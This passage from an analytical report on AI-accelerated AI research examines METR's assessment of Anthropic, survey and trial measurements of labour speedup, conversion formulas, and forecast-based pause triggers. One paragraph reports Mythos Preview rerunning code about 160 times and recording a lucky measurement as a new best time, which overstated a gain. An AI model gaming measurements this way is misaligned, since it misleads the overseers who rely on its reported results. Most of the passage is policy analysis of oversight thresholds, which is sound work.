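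METR tested Mythos 5 before release on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The results were consistent with Mythos 5 being roughly on trend, but the tasks were not hard enough to set an upper limit on its ability. Anthropic also relied on unpublished internal measures of how much AI sped up its work. It described the speedup as meaningful but well short of a sustained doubling, and stronger in engineering than in research judgement.

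Several later releases did not affect the slope, because the calculation counts only models that set a record. Anthropic (2026) reported in May that Claude Opus 4.8 did not surpass Mythos Preview. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 found that model no more capable overall than Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5.

By September the estimates had begun to rise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 still reported no sustained doubling attributable to AI. But Mowshowitz reports that the same card put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, and that the card for a model in Anthropic's smaller Haiku line put it at about 1.7. METR estimated 1.9 in November, after adding three unreleased models.

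On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold. Its filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), bases the finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress," not on observations of current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

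| Date in 2026 | Model or document | Evidence on the pace | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Slope ratio of 1.86 to 4.3 | Threshold not crossed |
| April | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.0 point above the old line | Not a new record |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | 2.4 points above Mythos Preview | Threshold not crossed |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times the old pace, according to Mowshowitz | No sustained doubling due to AI |
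| November 9 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not reported by Zinner | This model does not meet the threshold, with some uncertainty |
| November 10 | Filing to investors | Overall pace and expected future models | Threshold met |

On Anthropic's account, a company that paused in April because of the slope ratio would have been responding to a false alarm caused by a human advance. It would also have paused seven months before Anthropic decided that the threshold had been met. METR found that AI's contribution grew over time, so both judgements could be correct for their dates. The April data could not have distinguished a one-off step from the start of a lasting acceleration, which required data from the models that finished training between July and October.

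### What attribution requires

Claiming that AI caused an acceleration requires comparing the company's actual progress with the progress it would have made without AI. Researchers have to estimate progress without AI because nobody can observe it.

METR's best estimate is that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the speedup at Anthropic, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* and Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). If this means 80% of the extra pace, AI alone raised progress to about 1.7 times its old speed (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), and other causes added the remaining 0.2. METR's full range for the speedup is 1.3 to 3 times, so AI alone would have raised progress to between about 1.2 and 2.6 times its old speed. Even if METR's percentage is exactly right, it is therefore unclear whether AI alone has doubled the pace.

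Randomised trials are the most direct way to estimate what would happen without AI. A company could list research tasks, randomly choose which ones staff may do with AI, and compare completion times. The two groups of tasks will be similar on average, so a consistent difference in time is due to AI. Such a trial measures the labour speedup on those tasks but not the effect on overall progress, and it misses work that nobody would attempt without AI.

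A trial of overall progress would have to randomise whole projects. For example, a company could give several pairs of teams the same chips and the same goal, and bar one team in each pair from using AI for six months. This would slow half the teams. It would also understate AI's total contribution, because the barred teams would still benefit from tools and models that AI had helped to build, but it would at least show whether the newest models make a difference.

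Surveys are cheaper, but respondents have to imagine how fast they would have worked without AI. Tracing how particular advances were made relies less on imagination. An investigator lists the improvements that went into a model, finds out who proposed, tested and implemented each one, and checks the timeline. When Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview, it acknowledged a selection bias, because it had followed up only claims that the AI had done something impressive and so would have missed any help that went unnoticed.

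Tracing also requires separating real improvements from lucky measurements. In one session at Anthropic, Mythos Preview finished speeding up a piece of code and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated the same code in the hope of a better measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best time, although it had noted that the typical time was about 7.58. An investigator who relied on the record would have credited AI with a nonexistent 1.4% gain.

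Another approach is to give a model a research problem that people have already solved privately, and see how much of the solution it finds. Outside testers tried this with Mythos Preview on an unpublished machine-learning task. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Claude Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find, build and test the insights Mythos Preview found. This result is evidence that a model could have produced an advance, but not that it did. The task was also unusually easy to check.

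METR argued partly by ruling out other causes. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez reports that METR also considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough, and concluded that these might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. That last step is uncertain, because the faster pace of 2024 persisted for at least a year and a half while AI contributed little to research. A new approach to training can keep producing gains for a long time. Persistence alone therefore doesn't show that AI is the cause, and METR's conclusion depends on its other evidence.

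### Who can check the cause

Most of that other evidence is not public, because Anthropic redacted it. METR kept only the right to disclose whether the redactions had affected its findings. METR, which saw the redacted evidence, says much of it has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations are very uncertain about how to combine it. McCandlish wrote, in the statement carried by ETV Bharat, that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much."

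Outsiders can check whether the trend has accelerated, at least for released models, but they cannot check the cause. Cotra had seen only the public version of METR's report when she judged that Anthropic had crossed its threshold, so her view of the cause depends on METR's, like everyone else's. McCandlish promised a separate analysis by Anthropic, which had the most data and the most at stake, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

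Attribution also takes time. METR's investigation took 11 weeks. In Chan and colleagues' fast scenario, Davidson's six-month condition fires when research is running at 2.8 times its old pace, and 11 weeks later research is running at almost 4.5 times the old pace. A company that waited for such an investigation to finish before responding would lose most of the benefit of the shorter window. Davidson's rule avoids this by having the company pause first and then look for the cause while paused. A company could also shorten the investigation by giving outside evaluators access before any trigger fires. Anthropic has committed to this, and McCandlish cites the METR assessment as an example of why it is useful.

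## Whether measured research speedups can give earlier warning

A rate trigger fires late partly because capability scores describe finished models, which reflect research done months earlier. A company could instead measure how much AI is speeding up its researchers now. It could do this within weeks of giving staff a new model, without waiting for the successor that the model helps build. This would also measure AI's contribution directly, so the company would not have to work out later whether extra chips or a human discovery had caused scores to rise faster.

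In April Anthropic discounted its steep slope ratio partly because any AI that caused it would have predated Claude Mythos Preview. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety research group Redwood Research, calls this reasoning backward, because if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause a larger one. Measuring how much the new model speeds up staff would test this without waiting for the next point on the trend.

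The difficulty is that a company can measure a labour speedup, while a trigger on the pace of AI progress needs a progress multiplier.

### From labour speedup to progress multiplier

Greenblatt's conversion between the two allows for the limited supply of chips for experiments, and for the part of AI progress that comes from larger training runs, which faster staff do not enlarge. Let L be the labour speedup, a the weight of labour in software research, and s the share of AI progress that comes from software. If AI changes nothing but the speed of staff, then

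progress multiplier = s × L^a + (1 − s)

Greenblatt sets a, the weight on labour, at 0.55, leaving 0.45 for computing power, and sets s, software's share of overall progress, at two-thirds. With a fourfold labour speedup, software research runs 4^0.55 = 2.14 times as fast, and overall progress runs (2/3 × 2.14) + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast. Overall progress doubles when software research runs 2.5 times as fast, which takes a labour speedup of 5.3. The formula describes the pace at one moment and does not account for ideas getting harder to find.

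It also assumes that faster staff can partly make up for scarce chips, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. If they can't, the multiplier has a ceiling. In the earlier example of a project split evenly between staff work and waiting, even infinitely fast staff would only double the pace of research. Overall progress would never exceed 1.67 times its old pace, so faster staff alone could never fire a trigger set at a doubling of that pace.

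The definition of L matters as much as the exponents. Greenblatt defines it as the factor by which everyone at the company would have to speed up, in everything they do, to make up for losing AI. He distinguishes this from three other quantities that people call productivity gains: how many more staff the company would need without AI, how much longer last week's work would have taken without it, and what fraction of the work AI does. Adding staff helps less than speeding up existing staff by the same factor, and last week's work may include things that nobody would have done without AI.

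Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours a week on her main project, where AI makes her one and a half times as fast, and ten hours building a data dashboard that would have taken her 100 hours alone. Without AI the same week's work would have taken 145 hours, so she might report a speedup of 3.6. But if each of those 100 dashboard hours is worth only 15% of an hour on the main project, she has done the equivalent of 60 unaided hours on the main project in 40 hours, a speedup of 1.5.

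### Surveys

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company polled 130 people across its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This wording is meant to exclude extra work, such as dashboards, that people wouldn't have done without AI. Anthropic still expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition.

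METR (2026) ran a larger survey between February and April, with 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. It asked about speed and value separately. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on which of three questions METR used to measure value. One of these asked respondents how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

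These respondents were not a random sample. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and METR found many of the others through its own contacts. METR's own staff, who knew about earlier findings that people overrate AI's help, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked at seven people who had claimed a tenfold gain in value or more on at least two questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

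Exaggeration would do less harm if a trigger depended only on change. If staff always report twice the true figure, a reported rise from 2 to 4 still indicates a doubling. But a level trigger set at a labour speedup of 5.3 would, with the same exaggeration, fire when the true speedup was about 2.7. The surveys are therefore more informative about direction than about level. METR's respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027.

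METR advises AI companies to ask about value and to question managers or productivity researchers, who are closer to decisions about what AI tools are worth. It also stresses sample size. Anthropic's surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents.

### Randomised trials

METR ran the best-known randomised trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks in advance, and METR randomly assigned each one to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%), although the developers believed it had sped them up by about 20%.

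That result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, who completed more than 800 tasks. Among the ten who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the 47 newcomers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These central estimates correspond to labour speedup factors of about 1.2 and 1.04, and both intervals include zero effect.

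METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided listing problems that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Others ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long any single task had taken.

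The bias from withheld tasks can be large. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. The true saving is 26%, a speedup of 1.35. If the developer withholds the two tasks where AI helps most, the measured saving is 10%, a speedup of 1.11.

This bias is a problem for an early warning because it grows as AI becomes more useful. METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, better pay, and choosing the tasks itself. It could also assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI, but that would deter even more AI enthusiasts from taking part. An AI company could avoid some of the problem by making participation part of the job. Comparing trials over time would still be hard because, as Chan and colleagues point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, human participants differ in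 skill and perform less consistently than AI.

### Counting code

Companies already record how much code their staff produce. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Industry-wide counts are even harder to interpret. GitHub, the main platform for sharing code, recorded about a billion code changes in 2025 and by mid-2026 was on course for about 14 billion a year. AI can inflate the amount of code by writing longer code for the same function, and it can inflate the number of pull requests, which are proposals to merge a change into a shared codebase, by splitting one change into several.

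Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to convert Anthropic's figure into a labour speedup. He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI helps with nothing else. If code and other work are neither strong complements nor close substitutes, output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.83.

The estimated speedup changes little under other assumptions. If code is of little use without other research work, researchers move their time away from coding. They could then have merged eight times as much code only if AI made them about 23 times as fast at coding, and the time this frees for other work yields an overall speedup of 2.75. If code can largely replace other work, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so coding only 4.2 times as fast explains the eightfold rise, and the overall speedup is 3.07.

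Longer code is a bigger problem. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers who had both AI-allowed and AI-disallowed tasks wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa takes a middle value of 1.83, which he calls sketchy, and also assumes that AI helps less with the most important code, which lowers the estimated speedup to about 2. He settles on roughly 2.5, but notes that people at METR disagree with him and that only Claude had checked the mathematics.

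This method is appealing because a company can repeat it every quarter. Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, and 8 times in the second. Kwa's square-root rule converts these figures to labour speedups of 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8, which Greenblatt's formula converts to progress multipliers of 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5. Anthropic's system cards did not report a speedup of about 1.5 until September. The code counts may have given the company several months' notice, but only if both conversions are right. Outsiders did not see the figures until June.

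### Tests on fixed tasks

Anthropic tests how much its models can speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns against treating these results as real training speedups, because they depend on how much room for improvement the original code leaves.

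The result is also not a labour speedup, because it covers only one kind of work. If such optimisation took 5% of researchers' time, doing it instantly would make them about 5% faster.

Anthropic has also tested models on research judgement, which people still mostly supply. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher took a wrong turn, and asked models for the next step without showing them what happened next. A separate Claude model judged the answers. Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64%. On 127 other moments where the researcher had chosen well, models beat the human only about 20% of the time. Such a test can show whether AI is starting to take over a task that limits research, but it doesn't produce a number for the formula.

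The announcements of September 2026 do not measure research speedups. OpenAI's "automated research intern" is a claim about capability, and Anthropic's figure of 26% is a share of work done. Greenblatt doubts that anyone can convert such shares into a labour speedup, partly because people spend time gathering the context they need to direct the AI, and it is unclear whether that counts as human or AI work.

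The table applies his formula to the evidence that gives a speedup. The trials and METR's survey covered people outside the leading AI companies, so their rows are only a rough guide to what happens inside them.

| Evidence | Sample | Labour speedup | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trial, early 2025 | 16 developers | 0.84 | 0.9 |
| METR's second trial, returning developers | 10 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
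| METR's second trial, new developers | 47 | 1.04 | 1.0 |
| METR's survey, value of work | 349 workers | 1.4 to 2 | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| Greenblatt's own guess for Anthropic | None | 1.55 | 1.2 |
| Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code | Anthropic's code contributors | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's poll | 130 staff | 4 | 1.8 |

### The dispute over conversion

Anthropic converts its own survey results very differently. In a passage of the Mythos Preview system card that Greenblatt quotes, it estimates that doubling overall progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe," or about 40-fold if the observed uplift is the poll's fourfold figure. Greenblatt is very sceptical. With his constants, a 40-fold labour speedup would make AI progress 5.4 times as fast.

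Anthropic has not published the calculation. In Greenblatt's formula, a doubling at 40 times implies a weight on labour of about 0.25. He regards anything from 0.3 to 0.7 as somewhat plausible, so the implied weight is just below his range. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the weight from spending, since each input's weight equals its share of the research budget if a company divides that budget efficiently. Labour's share is about a third, which puts the doubling point at 15.6 times, between Anthropic's position and Greenblatt's. But a company that cannot hire as many good researchers as it would like spends less on labour than labour's importance warrants, so the true weight may be higher than a third.

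The two sides may also disagree about what Anthropic observes. Greenblatt guessed that the labour speedup with Mythos Preview was about 1.55. Ten times that is 15.5, almost exactly the doubling point that labour's share of spending implies. On this reading, Anthropic's statement would be reasonable, but its survey would badly exaggerate the speedup. Greenblatt allows that Anthropic might only mean that its survey would have to show 40, with no clear relation between the survey's answers and any real speedup. In that case the survey is of little use for a trigger.

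He also reports that, as he understands it, the model of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI timelines, would require a labour speedup of about 8. He doesn't quote this figure from the model, but it is plausible. He describes his own formula as a simplified version of that model with somewhat different constants, and small changes to those constants bring the required speedup to about 8. Lowering the weight on labour from 0.55 to 0.44 gives 8.0, and cutting software's share of progress from two-thirds to a half gives 7.4.

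METR's later assessment of Anthropic gives some evidence on who is right. By the previous section's calculation, AI alone had raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its old level. That would require a labour speedup of 3.7 under Greenblatt's constants, or about 18 with a weight of 0.25. Nobody has reported a speedup close to 18, so the central estimate favours Greenblatt. The question remains open because the low end of the range for AI's contribution was 1.2, which would require a labour speedup of only 2.9 even at the lower weight.

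### Where each conversion puts the trigger

The next table keeps software's share at two-thirds and varies only the weight on labour. The last column gives the trigger point for a company that wants to respond when AI has doubled the pace of overall progress.

| Conversion | Weight on labour | Multiplier at a fourfold labour speedup | Labour speedup that doubles progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's high value | 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
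| Greenblatt's central value | 0.55 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| AI Futures Project, as Greenblatt understands it | 0.44 (implied) | 1.6 | 8 |
| Labour's share of spending | 0.33 | 1.4 | 16 |
| Greenblatt's low value | 0.3 | 1.3 | 21 |
| Anthropic, taking the poll at face value | 0.25 (implied) | 1.3 | 40 |

The choice of row could move the trigger by years. Suppose a company's labour speedup is 2 and grows by half each year, roughly the growth that METR's respondents reported between 2025 and 2026. It would reach 3.7 after a year and a half, 5.3 after two years and five months, and 40 after more than seven years. Setting the trigger too high would also be a worse error than setting it too low. If the company sets it at 40 and Greenblatt's central value is right, progress will be more than five times as fast as before when the trigger fires. If the company sets it at 3.7 and the true weight is 0.25, it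 will hold a review when progress is about 1.3 times as fast as before.

The labour speedup that sets off a trigger also depends on which kind of progress has to double. Kwa uses Greenblatt's exponents but puts the doubling point at a labour speedup of 3.5, because he counts research output and leaves out AI progress from larger training runs. That figure suits Davidson's alarm, which counts only software progress. By the same arithmetic, Davidson's danger threshold, a tripling, corresponds to a labour speedup of 7.4. Anthropic's threshold covers overall progress, so the matching figure is 5.3.

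Kwa also worries about any threshold that counts only AI's help to staff. If computing power grew eightfold over the two years in which the labour speedup rose to 3.5, research input would be 5.1 times its starting level when the threshold was met, because the extra chips multiply the effect of faster staff. He concludes that progress would be 5.1 times as fast. This probably overstates the danger, since much of the past growth in research effort only kept progress steady as ideas got harder to find. But companies still have good reason to report their growth in computing power alongside the speedup.

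### How precise a reading could be, and who could take it

Suppose a company measures a labour speedup of 4 and trusts the figure to within a factor of 1.5, so the true value could be from 2.7 to 6. If it also accepts any weight on labour from 0.3 to 0.7, the progress multiplier could be from 1.2 to 2.7. METR's range for the speedup at Anthropic, which rested largely on a year of capability scores, was 1.3 to 3. A speedup measurement is thus about as imprecise as an estimate from the trend in capability scores, but it can be available months earlier.

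Better surveys would narrow the range only partly. Even if the company knew that the labour speedup was exactly 4, the multiplier could be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.1. If it knew instead that the weight was 0.55, the range would be 1.5 to 2.1, so it needs to measure both. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and computing power, with AI labour as a cheaper substitute for people. If teams with twice the labour and the same chips made 46% more progress, the weight would be 0.55, and if they made 19% more, it would be 0.25. A company could run such an experiment with its agents before any trigger came close to firing.

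It could also check Kwa's assumptions with data it already has or could easily collect. If researchers now spend a much smaller share of their time on coding than they did in 2024, code and other research work are complements, and making coding faster will speed up research less and less. Chan and colleagues propose automatic time-tracking software to measure this, though they note privacy concerns.

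Outsiders cannot do most of this measurement because they lack the time records, the data on how computing power is divided and, in the first months, the model itself. The companies have all three, but they also have reasons to overstate the speedup to impress customers and investors, or understate it to stay below their own thresholds. Staff may also misjudge their own speed, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

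Greenblatt would like an outside body to interview employees, managers and leaders, and to use the same questions at every company. He would rather hear from a few people who understand the definitions and have thought about forecasting than from a representative sample. METR would like to repeat its survey inside the major AI companies. Each approach could be used to check the other, because a small group of well-informed staff may share the same optimism, while a large survey includes people who have not understood the question.

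On present evidence, a measured speedup could justify a company review but not a long pause. If outside interviewers, code records and a team experiment all put the labour speedup above about 3.5, Greenblatt's central value would imply that software progress had doubled, and it would be worth checking quickly whether he is right. But estimates of the multiplier range from well below 2 to well above it, so these measurements cannot establish that overall progress has doubled. They also cannot show that progress sustains itself, since even the fourfold figure from the survey fell short of the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated.

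## Whether forecasts can give earlier warning

Speedup measurements describe current research, while a forecast trigger fires when the projected time until AI reaches a dangerous level falls below the time needed to prepare. Suppose a company needs 12 months to secure its models against theft by a state. The trigger would not fire if the company expected a dangerous model in 18 months, but it would fire with a forecast of 11 months, even if the company's current models were safe and progress had not sped up.

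### Rules that already look ahead

Some company rules contain a simple forecast. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since replaced, required a new round of full tests when a model performed as though it had at least four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) of the last fully tested model, or when six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had built up. The forecast is that a model well below a threshold will stay below it until one of these conditions is met.

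At the growth rates cited earlier, four- to fivefold a year for computing power and threefold for software, effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year. A fourfold gain then takes six or seven months, so it triggers tests about as often as the six-month calendar condition. If progress doubles in speed, the fourfold gain takes about three months and triggers tests sooner, while the calendar condition stays at six months. Anthropic used calendar time only because it had no way to measure how much the improvements that condition covers contribute.

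The same policy had an alert level, a capability below the dangerous one, meant to leave time to prepare. A model would reach it when it could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. By then, Anthropic aimed to be close to meeting its next security standard, and it would begin testing for the full research thresholds. The alert gave little time to prepare. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at just under five hours, in the middle of the alert range. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later, Anthropic already found it hard to rule out that the model could automate entry-level research.

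Forecasters can help decide where to put an alert level. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future, ran a pilot study with eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters," people with outstanding records at predicting world events. They asked how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029, and how the answer would change if AI passed certain tests. Many forecasters already expected AI to beat people at day-long research-engineering tasks by 2027, so that result would have changed their answers little. If AI beat people at open-ended research projects that take a month, the superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, close to the experts' 20%. An alert level at month-long projects would therefore persuade more sceptics than one at day-long tasks.

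### From 16 hours to two months

A projection can take its dangerous level from the proposal to halt at a two-month time horizon, roughly the time a good researcher needs for a conference paper. Two working months are about 334 hours. The longest horizon that METR's tasks could measure reliably in March 2026 was about 16 hours. Growing from 16 to 334 hours is a 21-fold increase, or 4.4 doublings. The table applies a rule that fires twelve months before the projected date, using three doubling times from METR's data and later estimates.

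| Doubling time | Time to a two-month horizon | Date reached | Rule fires | Horizon when it fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 13 months | April 2027 | April 2026 | 19 hours |
| 4 months | 17.5 months | About September 2027 | About September 2026 | 42 hours |
| 196 days | 28 months | July 2028 | July 2027 | 92 hours |

At the fastest pace, the rule fires within weeks of the starting measurement. METR did not add that measurement to its public chart until May 8, so an outsider would have learned of it after the deadline. At the slowest pace, the company has until July 2027. The 15-month gap between the two deadlines is longer than the preparation time and comes entirely from the choice of trend.

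The last column shows that, with a fixed doubling time, a forecast trigger is just a level trigger set lower. It differs from one only if the company updates its estimate of the doubling time, so that faster progress lowers the horizon at which the rule fires.

The forecast also depends on whether a two-month horizon is measured in working hours or clock hours. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* says that a doubling every 3.5 months leaves "roughly, hopefully, two years to prepare." METR's horizon counts hours of human work, so two months is 334 hours, and a 16-hour horizon would reach that in about 15 months at this pace. It would take close to two years only if two months meant 1,440 clock hours.

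### When the doubling time shrinks

All three rows assume a constant doubling time, which would not hold if progress were self-accelerating. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 15% less time than the one before. A two-month horizon then arrives after 13.6 months instead of 17.5. A company that needs twelve months to prepare, and still assumes four months per doubling, would start when the horizon reaches 42 hours. That happens after 5.4 months, which leaves only 8.2 months to prepare. Recalculating the pace from the latest full doubling would trigger preparation only about two weeks sooner, because later doublings will be faster still.

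The company would also struggle to notice its mistake. After six months, the horizon is 45 hours on the steady path and 47 hours on the accelerating one, a gap far too small for METR's measurements to detect.

The measured horizon could also shoot up without a matching jump in ability because long projects break into pieces more easily than short ones, as Cotra points out in a post on Planned Obsolescence (2026). A year of software work is mostly a collection of shorter jobs, while the debugging of one failing test can't usefully be split among several people. If AI agents can do 80-hour tasks reliably and manage the division of labour, they might soon handle projects of almost any length. Cotra doubts that this would work fully.

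For this reason the AI Futures Project no longer relies on time horizons alone. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when there will be an "automated coder," an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using it for coding. They are unsure whether any finite time horizon corresponds to this milestone. They prefer to extrapolate the coding speedup minus one, which is the part that AI adds. Kokotajlo's central values were a speedup of 2 in August 2026, a five-month doubling time for the added part, and a speedup of 20 at the milestone. The added part therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. With the 3.5-month doubling time that he calculated from Anthropic's staff surveys, the date is November 2027.

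Later polls fit the shorter doubling time better. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model in METR's assessment put their speedup at about 12x, compared with 4x in the spring survey. The added part (the speedup minus 1) rose from 3 to 11, doubling every three to four months. But the later polls were informal, and staff may exaggerate more as they grow more enthusiastic.

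### How forecasts have fared

Recent forecasts of benchmark results have mostly been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from April 20 to May 11, that asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, METR estimated 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so almost 90% of the expected growth, counted in doublings, had already happened with more than seven months of the year left. Anthropic had announced the model two weeks before the survey opened, but the panel did not allow for a jump that large.

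The same experts gave even odds that AI would reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% reliability by 2030, and the superforecasters by 2028. Reaching eight hours from 3 hours 6 minutes takes 1.4 doublings, or about nine months even at the slow long-run pace. The experts may have expected the trend to stall. A company with a trigger at eight hours and a twelve-month preparation time would have started preparing immediately if it had relied on the trend, but waited years if it had relied on the panel's forecasts.

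Some forecasters who followed the trend also underestimated progress. On January 14, Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. She had already raised her estimate above the long-run trend, which implied less than 20 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she raised her guess to over 100 hours. Earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of achieving its gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts had given it 8.6%.

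The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions. Its older model gave a median date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland held to 2030, and in August 2026 he judged his later date the better one. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, partly because they had cut their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

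The largest revision came in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of this happening before 2029. If the right date is July 2027, a twelve-month rule should have fired in July 2026, but the August forecast still put the event more than two years away.

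Forecasts have erred the other way on practical work, by overestimating what AI can do. Naam argues that the original *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, greatly overestimates the research tasks AI can complete inside OpenAI, a criticism he also makes of time horizons. In August the AI Futures Project estimated that the world was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, with AI's effect on research speed lagging well behind the other measures. By November, METR's estimate put that effect five months ahead of the scenario. A forecast trigger tied to *AI 2027* would have been early or late depending on which of its predictions a company followed.

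### Evidence on accelerating trends

A company using a forecast trigger would want to know how well forecasters predict a trend that is speeding up, but there is very little evidence because AI has noticeably sped up its own research only once.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most systematic test. It fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, to four measures of AI capability. It fitted each curve only to data up to a certain date, then used it to predict later results, mainly from the following six months. On three of the measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, a single straight line predicted poorly. The best predictor used one line for reasoning models and another for other models, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep.

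Several other upward-bending curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. A six-month test also provides little evidence about a twelve-month preparation rule, since curves that stay close for six months can be far apart after 18.

The other evidence comes from forecasts of AI's effect on research. In August, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues now take that 1.7 figure from METR's assessment. The forum essay *METR Time Horizons* predicted that AI would double the pace of research inside companies only once models had six-month horizons, in early 2028. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected a speedup of just 1.15 to 1.3 this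 year. All three forecasts look too slow, but all three are being judged against the same METR assessment. By the earlier calculation, METR's range for AI's own contribution is about 1.2 to 2.6, and at the low end Greenblatt would have been right.

### Arguments about models

A company that wants to avoid triggering a pause can dispute the forecast instead of the facts. On November 10, Lifland and colleagues published several forecasts of when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, each using a different method. The table shows the result of applying the twelve-month rule to each forecast.

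| Method | Forecast | Months away | Does the rule fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | 3 | Yes |
| Extending the recent improvement in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 | 8 or 10 | Yes |
| Extending the growing speedup from each ECI point | July or December 2027 | 8 or 13 | Depends on how much AI helped a year ago |
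| Extending the staff's reported speedups | Mid-2028 | About 19 | No |

Mowshowitz adds, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, that small changes in how fast an exponential speeds up can shift dates dramatically. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimated ratio of the new pace to the old ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across reasonable choices of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. A level that was two years away at the old pace is 22 months away at 1.1 times that pace, 17 months at 1.4, and eight months at 2.9.

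A company could avoid disputes over the forecasting method by fixing the data and formula in advance. But a formula fixed today will probably assume today's trend, so the company would need to change it if progress accelerated, which is when the forecast matters most. The company could instead fix several methods and act when any two forecast less time than it needs to prepare. The November forecasts would have triggered this rule.

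### Who makes the forecast

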